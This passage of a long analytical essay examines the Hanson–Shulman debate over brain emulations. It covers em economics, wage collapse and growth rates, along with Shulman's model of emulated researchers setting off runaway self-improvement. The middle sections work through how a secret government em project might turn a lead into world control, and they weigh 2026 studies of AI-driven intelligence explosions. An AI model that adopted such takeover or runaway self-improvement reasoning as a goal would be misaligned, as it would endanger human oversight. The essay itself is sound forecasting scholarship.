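Shulman also thought copies could help keep the peace. Two states that distrust each other could form joint inspection teams from copies of people on both sides. The inspectors could look at everything, including military secrets, because the two governments would restore them to a version saved before the inspection, before they could pass anything on. They could report whether they had found a violation only through public messages too short to hide a code in. Enough treaties of this kind could add up to a singleton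 that nobody had imposed by force. Shulman concluded that ems make a singleton easier to form. This raises the risk of one with terrible values, but lowers the risk that unrestrained competition will gradually strip ems of everything people care about.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty on small scales and much less on large ones. The parts of a brain share values more than the members of a family do, and the members of a team share them more than the citizens of a nation do. Hanson would have expected to see more shared values if they were as easy to create and as useful as Shulman supposed. Groups that share values can also coordinate badly.

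A superorganism that keeps restoring the same em also loses most of what its members learn. A copy that works as a plumber for a year learns things that a copy working as a lawyer doesn't, and there may be no way to merge the two into one mind. Hanson thought that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more cheaply. An em could agree before it was copied that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it. Owners would need property law anyway, to stop other groups of copies stealing from them. He wrote that Shulman had shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than ours, not that one would cover the whole world.

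This is a strong reply to the claim that markets would produce a single world superorganism. It is weaker against the scenario of a secret government project. Such a project could let its researchers keep their memories and accept less innovation from its police and soldiers, as armies have long accepted less initiative in return for obedience.

By the time of *The Age of Em*, Hanson had moved some way towards Shulman's view. In 2008 he had said copies would quarrel like twins. In his summary of the book, he says ems trust their clans, meaning all the copies of one person, more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans also try to keep members from arguing or competing with each other. He thinks strong central rulers are more feasible for ems, because a ruler can run faster than her subjects and put short-lived copies of herself in positions of trust. He also describes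 a "safe", in which two such copies examine secret information and send out only a single yes or no, much like Shulman's inspectors.

Hanson still expects many centres of power. About a thousand clans earn most of the wages, and shifting coalitions of clans compete for control of cities and firms. He accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks the surveillance it requires would be hard to manage. His evidence on war is mixed. Ems are poor, which suggests more war, but most are over fifty in subjective age, which suggests less. They would have little reason to fear death, but would fear the destruction war causes. He also expects most of them to live in a few huge cities, and Scientific American points out that a few big bombs could then kill almost everyone. That would make war more terrible for both sides, but also make a successful first strike more decisive.

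### How much is a year's lead worth?

How much a project gains from a one-year lead depends on how fast its ems run. At a hundredth of human speed, each em does less than four days of thinking in that year. Yudkowsky, describing a world that already had advanced nanotechnology, imagined ems running at ten thousand times human speed. At that rate, a lead of fifty minutes gives each em almost a year of thinking. He said he didn't really believe in this future, and accepted that slow early ems would give their owners no special advantage unless the ems could quickly make themselves smarter.

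The speed of the first ems depends mainly on whether computers, scans or cell models are ready last. Hanson's 2008 scenario of close rivals and gradual savings fits the case where computers come last much better than the other two. Which case is more likely depends on neuroscience and engineering, and so does whether loyal copies stay loyal and useful when their owners keep resetting them.

Better brain models won't settle whether a government would seize the project, or whether its rivals would treat the seizure as the start of a war, because these are questions about how states behave. Shulman seems to have the stronger case here, at least on nationalisation. It is hard to believe that a major power would leave a private company in sole control of an unlimited supply of workers and soldiers. But a government that seized the project would still be far from ruling the world, since its rivals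 may have nuclear weapons and emulation projects of their own.

Shulman's secret government project succeeds only if several things go right. Suppose a reader gives a government a 70% chance of taking control of the leading project, a 50% chance of keeping its ems loyal enough to use against its rivals, and a 10% chance of turning its lead into control of the world before those rivals catch up or go to war. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the combined chance is 3.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a reader can doubt most of Shulman's story and still put the risk above 1%. The 10% matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how much faster emulated researchers could improve their own technology than the humans trying to catch up.

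## Could emulated researchers set off runaway improvement?

Shulman's guest post of 22 November 2008, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", includes a simple mathematical model of his claim that a project could use copies of its own engineers to extend its lead. The process starts once running an emulated engineer costs less than employing a human one.

### Shulman's equation

Shulman used three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving em design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing hardware the project can use, in arbitrary units. The efficiency level, *e*, is the effective number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. An em that thinks twice as fast as a person counts as two researchers.

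Multiplying *h* by *e* gives the number of researchers at work, and each of them adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The left side is the rate at which knowledge grows. Efficiency, *e(s)*, depends on how much research the project has already done. Shulman treated *h* as fixed in the short run. He did not say what shape *e(s)* has, and whether improvement runs away depends almost entirely on that shape.

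His argument has four steps. First, a few thousand humans are still making good progress when ems first become cheaper than the people who design them, since that progress brought the cost down. Second, a project with a large share of the available hardware can then run a workforce that is orders of magnitude larger, and better on average because it copies only its best people. Third, every software improvement multiplies this workforce, so improvements are worth more to a project with more hardware. With little hardware, diminishing returns may cancel out the gains, but with a lot, the feedback causes an intelligence explosion. Fourth, the project can get the hardware through nationalisation or by quietly earning, borrowing or bargaining for it.

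Shulman thought a government could run many millions of ems at once, because each would cost less than a highly paid worker. But at $100,000 a year each, even a million ems would use $100 billion of computing a year. A major state could perhaps afford that, but a company secretly selling novels and computer games would need a long time to earn it.

### Working through the numbers

Suppose the project's efficiency, *e*, is proportional to *s*ᵃ, where *s* is its knowledge. The exponent *a* is the percentage by which efficiency rises when knowledge rises by 1%. To double its efficiency, the project has to double its knowledge if *a* is 1, or quadruple it if *a* is 0.5.

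Now give the project 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, which is what a thousand people produce in ten years. Give it a million units of hardware, each running one researcher. A million researchers produce another 10,000 researcher-years in a hundredth of a year, so at constant efficiency the first doubling of knowledge takes about 3.7 days. But efficiency rises as they work. For any *a* other than 1, the solution is:

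e(t) / e(0) = [1 + (1 − a)kt]^(a/(1 − a))

Here *t* is time in years, and *k* is the starting number of researchers divided by the starting stock of knowledge, which is 100 in this example. If *a* is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at the rate *k*.

| Exponent *a* | With a million units of hardware | With a hundred thousand units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 51 times the starting efficiency after a year | 6 times after a year |
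| 1 | Doubles every 2.5 days | Doubles every 25 days |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 7.3 days | Infinite after 73 days |

When *a* is below 1, knowledge grows only as a power of time. At *a* = 0.5, efficiency first doubles in 7.3 days, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. When *a* is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Efficiency can't really become infinite, so the equation no longer describes the project by then.

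In this model, a project could leave everyone behind without runaway improvement. Even in the slowest row, the leader starts the year with a million researchers and ends it with the equivalent of 51 million. With the same *a*, a rival that still relied on a thousand human researchers would raise its efficiency by about 5%.

### Does more hardware turn a crawl into an explosion?

Shulman wrote that growth would be a steady doubling only if *e* were a very specific function of *s*, and a different one for each value of *h*. Otherwise self-improvement would become very slow or, with ten times the hardware, give "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

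The equation doesn't support this. Hardware only multiplies the right-hand side, so a project with ten times as much hardware follows the same path ten times as fast. If *a* is 0.5, the smaller project in the table also becomes 51 times as efficient, but it takes ten years. In both projects, each doubling takes longer than the last. With *h* fixed, only *a* determines whether doublings get faster or slower.

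A real threshold, where extra hardware turns a stall into rapid growth, needs another assumption. For example, some of the project's knowledge might go out of date as chip designs change. If *a* is 1, the project loses a tenth of its knowledge each year, and the other starting numbers are unchanged, 1,000 units of hardware would be just enough to replace what it loses. With 100 units its knowledge would shrink, and with 10,000 it would double about every nine months.

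Hardware might also grow with knowledge, because a project with better ems can earn more money and buy more computers. The exponents for the two effects then add. If efficiency rises as *s* to the power 0.6 and hardware as *s* to the power 0.5, the combined exponent is 1.1 and growth accelerates, though neither effect would be enough alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, include a similar loop in their model of AI companies but leave it out when they put numbers into the model, partly because they expect it to be slower than the software loop.

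Shulman's claim is stronger as a point about races between projects. Rivals catch up in calendar time, so if the same path takes ten years on one project's hardware and one year on another's, that difference could decide who wins.

### If the easy gains go first

In Shulman's equation, Hanson's view that the easy savings come first means that *a* starts high and then falls.

Suppose each doubling of cumulative research effort produces two doublings of the ems' efficiency until they are a thousand times as efficient as at the start, and a tenth of a doubling after that. On a million units of hardware, the thousandfold gain takes about three and a half days. The next doubling of efficiency takes about 66 days, and the one after that takes 92 years. Progress slows sharply after the initial burst, but by then the project has the equivalent of a billion researchers.

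Hanson's better reply is that much of the burst may be over before Shulman's process begins. In Hanson's scenario the first em is far too expensive to employ, so human engineers have to find many of the easy savings before any em can replace them. In his first step, Shulman answers that humans will still be improving ems at a good rate when ems become cheap enough to join them. That could be true even if the rate were about to fall, and neither man had data on when it would.

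Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples but has so far reached only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easier improvements. An emulated engineer could make improvements as difficult as those made by the engineer she was copied from, but others would already have spent years finding the easier ones.

A contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, gives some idea of how much work it takes to find improvements. It resembles Hanson's search for savings because contestants try to get the same result with less computing. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours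 of human work. With gains compounding, the whole improvement would have taken about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. METR called its estimate very uncertain, and an average doesn't show whether later gains took more work than earlier ones. When METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to improve, they made only small contributions.

### Wholesale and retail researchers

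Hanson said that Shulman's argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". Selling ems would make the leader rich, he argued, but other people with money could also spend it on research. And a project that was good at making ems would not necessarily be good at making them cheaper. Yudkowsky replied that the project would use its ems as researchers, so whoever had the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost.

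The opportunity cost of using something is what its owner could have got from the best alternative. Suppose the hardware for one em engineer costs $20,000 a year, and a customer would pay $100,000 a year to rent her. If the project keeps her for its own research, it gives up that $100,000, so using her costs the project as much as it would cost the customer. Yudkowsky still thought the leaders would get their ems "wholesale instead of retail", and that this advantage would keep growing. Hanson answered that if buying internally saved so much, firms would join large cooperatives to do it. In practice, he said, conglomerates set internal prices inefficiently and are often worth more broken up.

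Who is right depends on whether the project can get more hardware. If it can't, every em doing research takes the place of one who could be earning $100,000, as Hanson said. If it can rent another computer for $20,000, it can add a researcher for that price without turning away a customer. The other $80,000 that an em could earn is monopoly profit, which lasts only until someone else can make ems as cheaply.

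Shulman's own reply relied more on secrecy than on price. While only one project knew how to make a cost-effective em, a dollar spent on research would buy that project far more than it would buy anyone else. Selling the technology would put this advantage at risk, because courts might not be able to protect the design once it was out. Yudkowsky added that many companies keep their source code private and sell services based on it. AI developers now do much the same. They sell access to their most advanced systems, but they use them internally first, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes.

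Miller argued that a firm with a cost-effective design would have no financial advantage over a rival that still needed a lot of time and capital to develop one, if investors expected the rival to make a profit eventually, because they would lend it whatever it needed. Shulman accepted this only where property was secure enough for lenders to expect repayment, and where a firm could approach them without prompting a government to seize the technology. If a firm used a loan to set off an intelligence explosion, its creditors could no longer take it to court and would have to rely on its honour.

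Miller's point is correct but limited. B can raise money in capital markets, but it can't hire a million engineers who already know the field, because no such people exist. Even with unlimited credit, B would be trying to catch up using human researchers.

### What studies of AI research have found

Economists now use almost the same equation to ask whether AI could speed up AI research in a self-sustaining way. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, the quality of AI software, *A*, grows as follows:

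dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Progress then speeds up if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the same condition and calls the evidence inconclusive.

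This *r* corresponds to Shulman's *a*. If λ is 1, the equation implies that *A* grows roughly as accumulated research to the power 1/β, so *r* and *a* are equal. Shulman left the value of *a* open, but there are now estimates of it.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, together spanning 0.38 to 3.2, and only one of the three lies entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a similar figure of 1.25, taken from earlier work on several kinds of software.

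As an illustration, Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. If AI did all the research and software quality first doubled in 4.5 months, each later doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A λ of 1.40 is rather odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by more than two and a half, when one would expect some of them to duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years.

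These calculations assume full automation, which AI has not reached. To allow for partial automation, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers: the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable models, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. They put the return to research at 1 and the gain in capability at 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The gain in research effort therefore has to be at least 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

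Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement is not happening yet. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its models made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so productivity rose by about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them add that they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

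Emulation would remove the most uncertain of the three numbers. An em can do everything the scanned engineer could do, so running ems 1% more efficiently gives the project 1% more researchers. If research needed only researchers, runaway improvement would depend only on the first number, the return to research. A return of 1 is the boundary between steady growth and acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the same two effects differently. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. A runaway needs fast progress in both, because otherwise people become a bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, or the available computing is spread too thinly. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

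Ems would meet the capability condition as soon as they were good enough to employ, so the remaining question is efficiency. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The evidence is compatible with all three values. Using 0.45 as the exponent in the worked example with a million units of hardware makes ems 27 times as efficient after a year. With 1.07, the equation reaches infinity after 52 days, and with 2.52, it does so in less than three days.

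The evidence is also about a different technology. Existing estimates of *r* mostly measure the fall in the computing needed to train a model of a given quality. An em gets its skills from a scan, so the computing needed to run it matters instead. Chan and colleagues say that this quantity corresponds most directly to the size of an automated workforce, but nobody knows whether research to reduce it brings the same returns. They also warn that AI developers were buying much more computing while they improved their software, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. If so, the estimates of *r* are too high for a project with a fixed stock of computers.

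### Experiments and crowds

Researchers also need to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments keep needing this much computing, a million extra researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing in research. In their baseline model, labour readily replaces computing, so a shortage of computing need not stop runaway improvement. But a shortage could stop it if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs.

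Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic that feedback could overcome such obstacles, because better algorithms have historically also let experiments run on less compute. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for final training runs too. If experiments have to keep pace with ever larger runs, they remain just as much of a burden.

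This objection seems weaker for ems. An AI company keeps trying to build bigger and better models, while a project to make ems cheaper keeps trying to reproduce the same human brain, and each success makes the next trial em cheaper to run. But some tests won't speed up with the software. Engineers who need to compare a model with living tissue have to wait for the tissue, and to find out whether a shortcut drives an em mad after a year, they have to run the em for a subjective year.

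Cunningham and colleagues also describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of a system and then has to wait for another. Running an em involves at least two such parts, calculating what each neuron does and passing the results between chips. If each takes half the time, making the calculations infinitely fast only doubles the em's speed. In the Fudan simulation, communication between chips was the main problem, and neuron models that needed less computation would not have solved it.

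A further limit is the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. In Shulman's equation, twice as many researchers always produce knowledge twice as fast. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is always a ceiling, because some steps have to wait for others. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

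Better tools for dividing and coordinating work can raise the ceiling. Trammell finds that the usual results still hold if the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of researchers. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, automation may speed up growth without making it accelerate indefinitely.

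In the worked example, a million ems do ten years' work for a thousand people in 3.7 days. This requires somebody to divide a decade of research into a million pieces that each take less than four days. Sufficiently fast hardware would avoid this problem. A thousand ems running at a thousand times human speed would also do 10,000 researcher-years of work in 3.7 days, but each would live through ten years and could build on the previous year's results. The first ems may be too slow for this, especially if computers are the last of the necessary technologies to be ready.

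Copies of one engineer would be easy to coordinate, since they start with the same memories and ways of working, but they would also tend to miss the same ideas. Trammell thinks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI developers to overcome this lack of variety because artificial networks are easier to alter than human brains. Ems are copies of human brains, so an em project would have to scan more people to get more variety, and its researchers would then be somewhat harder to coordinate.

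Suppose only 10,000 of the leader's million ems can usefully work at once, all at human speed. The first doubling of knowledge then takes a year instead of 3.7 days. With *a* at 0.5, ems become 41% more efficient in that year, compared with 5% for the rival with a thousand human researchers. That lead could make the project's owners very rich, but rivals would still have time to respond.

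## Which conclusions change once other AI is allowed in?

Much of the economics in Hanson's scenario depends on the fact that anyone with one trained em can make copies as fast as they can buy hardware. A de novo AI that could do a person's job could be copied in the same way. Some of his conclusions should therefore still hold once other AI arrives, while others hold only if employers still want ems in particular.

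### From one willing lawyer to a subsistence wage

Hanson's 1994 argument starts from his assumption that human work stays valuable without human-level AI. In a note he points to a standard model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and capital:

Y = L^c × K^(1 − c)

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour and *K* is everything else used to produce it. In a competitive market, workers together receive the fraction *c* of output, however much capital there is. Suppose *c* is two-thirds, and copying multiplies the number of workers by 1,000 before anyone can add capital. Output rises a hundredfold, and the average wage falls to a tenth of what it was. More capital would raise wages again, but higher wages would also pay for more copies.

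Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, who would have her skills but not her job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether the copy's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy could even start out in debt for her own hardware, if she expected to earn enough to repay the loan. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Wages for contract lawyers keep falling until they reach the lowest that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept, and by then a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person. The result would be the same even if most uploads refused to be copied, so long as the willing ones were too numerous to agree to keep wages up.

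Workers in other professions would be protected only briefly. If a trade paid more than an upload's minimum, even after the cost of learning it, lenders could lend copies the money to retrain. Hanson expected janitors to be protected longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies.

Hanson thought selection among uploads would let wages fall toward bare subsistence, even though few capable people today would work for so little. Human values evolve slowly compared with technology, and wealth has been rising for only a few centuries, or about a dozen generations. Uploads could reproduce as fast as factories made hardware, and each copy would inherit the original's values exactly. Lenders would speed up this selection by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since those people would be the most likely to repay.

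He didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves without restraint to have companions would be numerous for a while, then lose out to those who invested in skills or in leisure that made them more productive. Selection would remove spending that didn't pay for itself and favour people who saw the end of a copy as little worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Children would be rare, because copying an adult is cheaper than raising a child.

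Each upload gets poorer in this process, but total wealth rises. Humans who owned diverse assets, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and keep getting richer. Humans who owned nothing but their ability to work would be in serious trouble, so Hanson advised his readers to diversify their assets.

In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once firms have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to tweak their minds.

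### How fast would the em economy grow, and for how long?

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. For *The Age of Em*, Hanson chose a doubling time of one month. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a conference talk (Hanson 2012), had already explained why growth might change so much. Factories can make machines quickly, but people can't be produced that fast, and a worker with 1,000 machines isn't much more productive than one with 500. If factories can make the workers too, the supply of workers no longer limits growth in this way.

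He estimated the new rate in two ways. The first was to ask how fast factories could copy themselves. In his review on Econlib, Caplan quotes the book's example of special 3D printers that can print about half of their own components in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half took no longer, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long.

The second was to extrapolate from history. In a talk about the book, Hanson said that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging and every 1,000 years under farming. By those figures, farming made growth 250 times faster, and industry made it about 67 times faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. The book's own estimate by this method is one week to one month, which is somewhat faster growth than his rounded figures imply.

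In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson says the early em era might last only a year or two by the calendar. This is also an extrapolation, based on a rough pattern in which each past era contained a similar total number of people. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so she would experience that era as one or two thousand years, though Hanson writes of several millennia. If the economy doubled every month, each doubling would take 83 years of her life, so the economy would seem to her to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

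Caplan calls the monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate, and he expects planning laws, scarce resources and slow human helpers to limit growth. Hanson replied that the same argument could have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling requires overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, not just some of them.

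An economy that doubled every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year and almost 17-million-fold in two. Hanson's reply shows that obstacles to growth don't last for ever, but gives little reason to think that people or ems would overcome each new one within a month. Caplan's doubts therefore seem reasonable, but they concern land, minerals and government, so they apply equally to an economy run by de novo AI.

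### What needs ems and what needs only copies

In his 2012 talk, Hanson separated the results that need ems from those that follow from any sufficiently capable robot. He defined a robot as a machine that factories can build, that can do most of what people do at work, and that has contents its owners can copy. He thought such robots would be enough to cause a population explosion of workers, very fast growth and the collapse of human wages, and that humans who owned property could live on their investments.

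Emulated workers also remember being human and have human personalities. They gossip, argue and fall in love. Hanson needed these traits for most of his detailed picture of em society, but not for its basic economics.

The table shows how the main conclusions fare when other AI is available. It assumes that this AI can eventually do nearly every job.

| Conclusion | Other AI arrives first | Both arrive together | Ems build the AI |
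| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human wages collapse | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Growth becomes much faster | Stands | Stands | Stands, and growth may speed up again |
| Em wages settle near the cost of hardware | Fails in most jobs | Weakens, because AI limits what ems can charge | Stands until AI is cheaper |
| The em population explodes | Fails | Weakens | Stands until AI is cheaper |
| Selection favours ems who will work for least | Fails | Weakens | Stands, and affects who builds the AI |
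| Humans live well on their investments | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens, because property has to survive a second upheaval |

### If other AI arrives first

Some reviewers of *The Age of Em* thought AI was more likely to arrive before emulations than after them. Calum Chace called Hanson's insistence on the opposite order dogmatic. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that it was no more dogmatic than Chace's own estimate. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in a long and mostly admiring review, also expected AI first. Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that he claimed less expertise on the likelihood of his premise than on its consequences.

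For people who work for a living, it makes little difference whether ems or other AI come first. An AI that can do their jobs for less drives down their wages just as an em would. Hanson noted in 1994 that his advice to diversify was also the right preparation for AI that arrived first.

Ems would be much worse off if other AI could do their work for less. In another note to the essay, Hanson suggested that the computers of 1994 might already be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, if anyone could write one. Suppose somebody does, and the AI costs $5,000 a year to run while an em lawyer's hardware costs $20,000. Nobody would lend money to make a copy of the em. Offering to work for very little wouldn't help her, because she can't live on less than her hardware costs. Without copies, there is no population explosion and no selection for the ems who will work for the least.

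Some people might still upload to live longer, and pay for it from savings. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives an example of how little this could cost. If running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, an em with $10 can run at a thousandth of that speed for ten cents a year, which is the interest on her $10 at 1%. She experiences about a week every twenty years, but her money never runs out. In a world like this, the number of ems would depend on how much people had saved before uploading and whether their savings remained safe.

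Competition would still select among AIs, since firms would run more copies of whichever ones earned most. But developers can change an AI's goals directly instead of searching for a rare person who already has suitable ones. As an example of where this could lead, Alexander describes a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Banks run by algorithms then replace its human shareholders, and other automated firms replace its human customers. He calls the result an "Ascended Economy", a term he associates with the writer Nick Land, and considers it pointless however fast it grows. Hanson's 1994 selection argument at least ends with people who value their own lives, but nothing in the economics guarantees the same for AI.

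Humans who owned shares could be very rich in this world, but would have fewer reasons to expect to stay rich. Hanson hoped that ems would leave human property alone because ems would rely on the same laws and have human friends and relatives. A de novo AI might rely on the same laws, but it would not remember growing up in a human family.

### If both arrive together

When employers can choose between ems and AI, an em's wage can't be higher than the cost of an equally good AI or lower than the cost of her hardware. If her hardware costs $20,000 a year and the AI costs $30,000, her wage has to fall between the two. If the AI's cost drops below $20,000, she loses the job. Em wages could therefore fall close to the cost of hardware, as Hanson predicted, sooner than they would without AI, but with fewer ems employed.

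AI that can do only part of a job could raise or lower demand for em workers. If software did nine-tenths of a lawyer's tasks, one em could handle ten times as many contracts. Whether firms then hired more em lawyers or fewer would depend on how many more contracts people wanted at the lower price. Hanson's book allows for a lot of this kind of AI, because he assumes only that other AI is less than halfway to human level.

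Cheap ems would also compete with software. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that as wages fall, employers use more labour and less of everything else, so poorly paid uploads would work with fewer computer tools. A program worth buying to save an hour of a human lawyer's time may not be worth buying to save an hour of an em's. If ems became cheap first, AI companies could lose customers for their less capable products.

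Caplan thought that Hanson exaggerated the difference between ems and other AI. He argued that employers would copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people, and would have reason to choose the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He expected humans to own these ems as slaves, and said that at least 90% of Hanson's details would then be wrong.

Hanson challenged Caplan to test the book on five random pages, and Caplan reported the results on Econlib. He concluded that Hanson was perhaps only 80% wrong. He agreed that successful teams of ems could quickly displace weaker ones, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He mostly rejected claims that depend on ems having human personalities and lives of their own, such as Hanson's account of how they would form clans and think about their identity. The claims he accepted would apply just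 as well to AI.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he didn't think the docility of ems mattered much for most of the book. For wages this seems right. An owner still has to pay for a slave em's hardware, so labour gets about as cheap as it would if she were free. Hanson had already quoted an earlier article of his in "Emulations Go Foom", where he wrote that his conclusions didn't depend much on whether ems were slaves, debtors or free tenants of their own bodies. But slavery greatly affects who gets the money. Hanson expects humans to end up with a small fraction of total wealth, whereas Caplan expects them to own everything, including the ems.

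Hanson also read up on the economics of slavery. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he said he still couldn't find a reason to expect all ems to be slaves, let alone slaves so docile that they lacked human personalities.

Alexander reached a conclusion similar to Caplan's, but for a different reason. He expected employers to alter ems with software versions of stimulants, suppress their interest in sex and control the parts of their brains that produce pleasure. An em altered this way might never want to think about anything but her current task. He saw almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and the Ascended Economy.

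Hanson answered that most human habits are useful at work. People who take breaks get more done, people whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and workers who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships. He pointed to Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still finds time to write long essays. Hanson doubted that drugs to stop Alexander's mind wandering would make him much more productive overall.

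This is a good reply for a world in which ems have to do all the work that computers can't. But if de novo AI is also available, employers who want a tireless worker with no other interests can probably buy an AI for less than it would cost to strip down a human mind. The jobs left for ems would then be the ones that benefit from human judgement, curiosity or charm. Fewer ems would have work, but those who did might be more like the people in Hanson's book and less like Caplan's robots.

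### If ems build it

Shulman's 2008 question about hand-coded AI involved an em who studies for a hundred years in eight hours, running about 110,000 times faster than a human. Her million copies, at a thousandfold speed-up, would each work for about 83 years in one month, or about 83 million person-years in total. They could also experiment on working emulations to learn how human minds operate, and use what they learned to design the AI.

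The first em project could hardly afford to run a million ems at a thousandfold speed-up for a month. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to her speed, so these ems would need as much hardware as a billion at human speed. At $20,000 a year for each human-speed em, that is $20 trillion a year, or about $1.7 trillion for the month.

A mature em economy could easily supply Shulman's million researchers. Hanson expects many billions of ems, perhaps trillions, typically running at a thousand times human speed. If there were ten billion ems at that speed, the researchers would be 0.01% of the population.

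Shulman was responding to a passage in Hanson's post about expanding and reorganising minds. Hanson expected further improvements to be very hard to find after the easy ones, but he granted that such an enormously wealthy society "may well be up to the task". He also thought that within a few years of faster growth, the economy might speed up again or reach its ultimate limits. When Shulman asked about hand-coded AI, Hanson replied that the scenario left it out. Hanson did not estimate how many person-years the work would take in either the post or the reply.

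Hanson later estimated that reaching human-level AI would take 200 to 400 years in total at a constant pace. According to Alexander, he had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5–10% of the way. Ems running a thousand times faster than humans would live through 400 years in less than five months. If progress depended only on how long researchers spent thinking, an em research community no larger than today's could reach human-level AI well within Hanson's year or two.

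The pace of research probably depends on more than how fast the researchers think. To emulated researchers running about a thousand times faster than humans, a computer experiment that takes a day would feel like almost three years. Hanson noted in 1994 that computers would seem slower to fast emulations, who would therefore find them less useful. A fast-growing emulation economy could supply many more computers, so researchers could run more experiments at once, but each experiment might still take a day.

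AI would also have to meet a higher standard to displace ems. A program that does a $100,000 job for $50,000 would be a great success today, but nobody would buy it in an economy where an em does the same job for $20,000. Hanson seems to have had this in mind in 1994, when he wrote that the upload era would end once AI reached human level "at competitive hardware costs". But the reward for meeting that standard would be far greater, because the economy would be much larger.

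He said the era could also end if people learned to modify minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of them. Ems could then gradually give way to something else. A commenter on Hanson's reply to Alexander pointed out that an em who did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an entire industry. Twenty-two successive savings of that size would cut the processing power needed by 90%, and by then it might be hard to say whether the worker was still an em.

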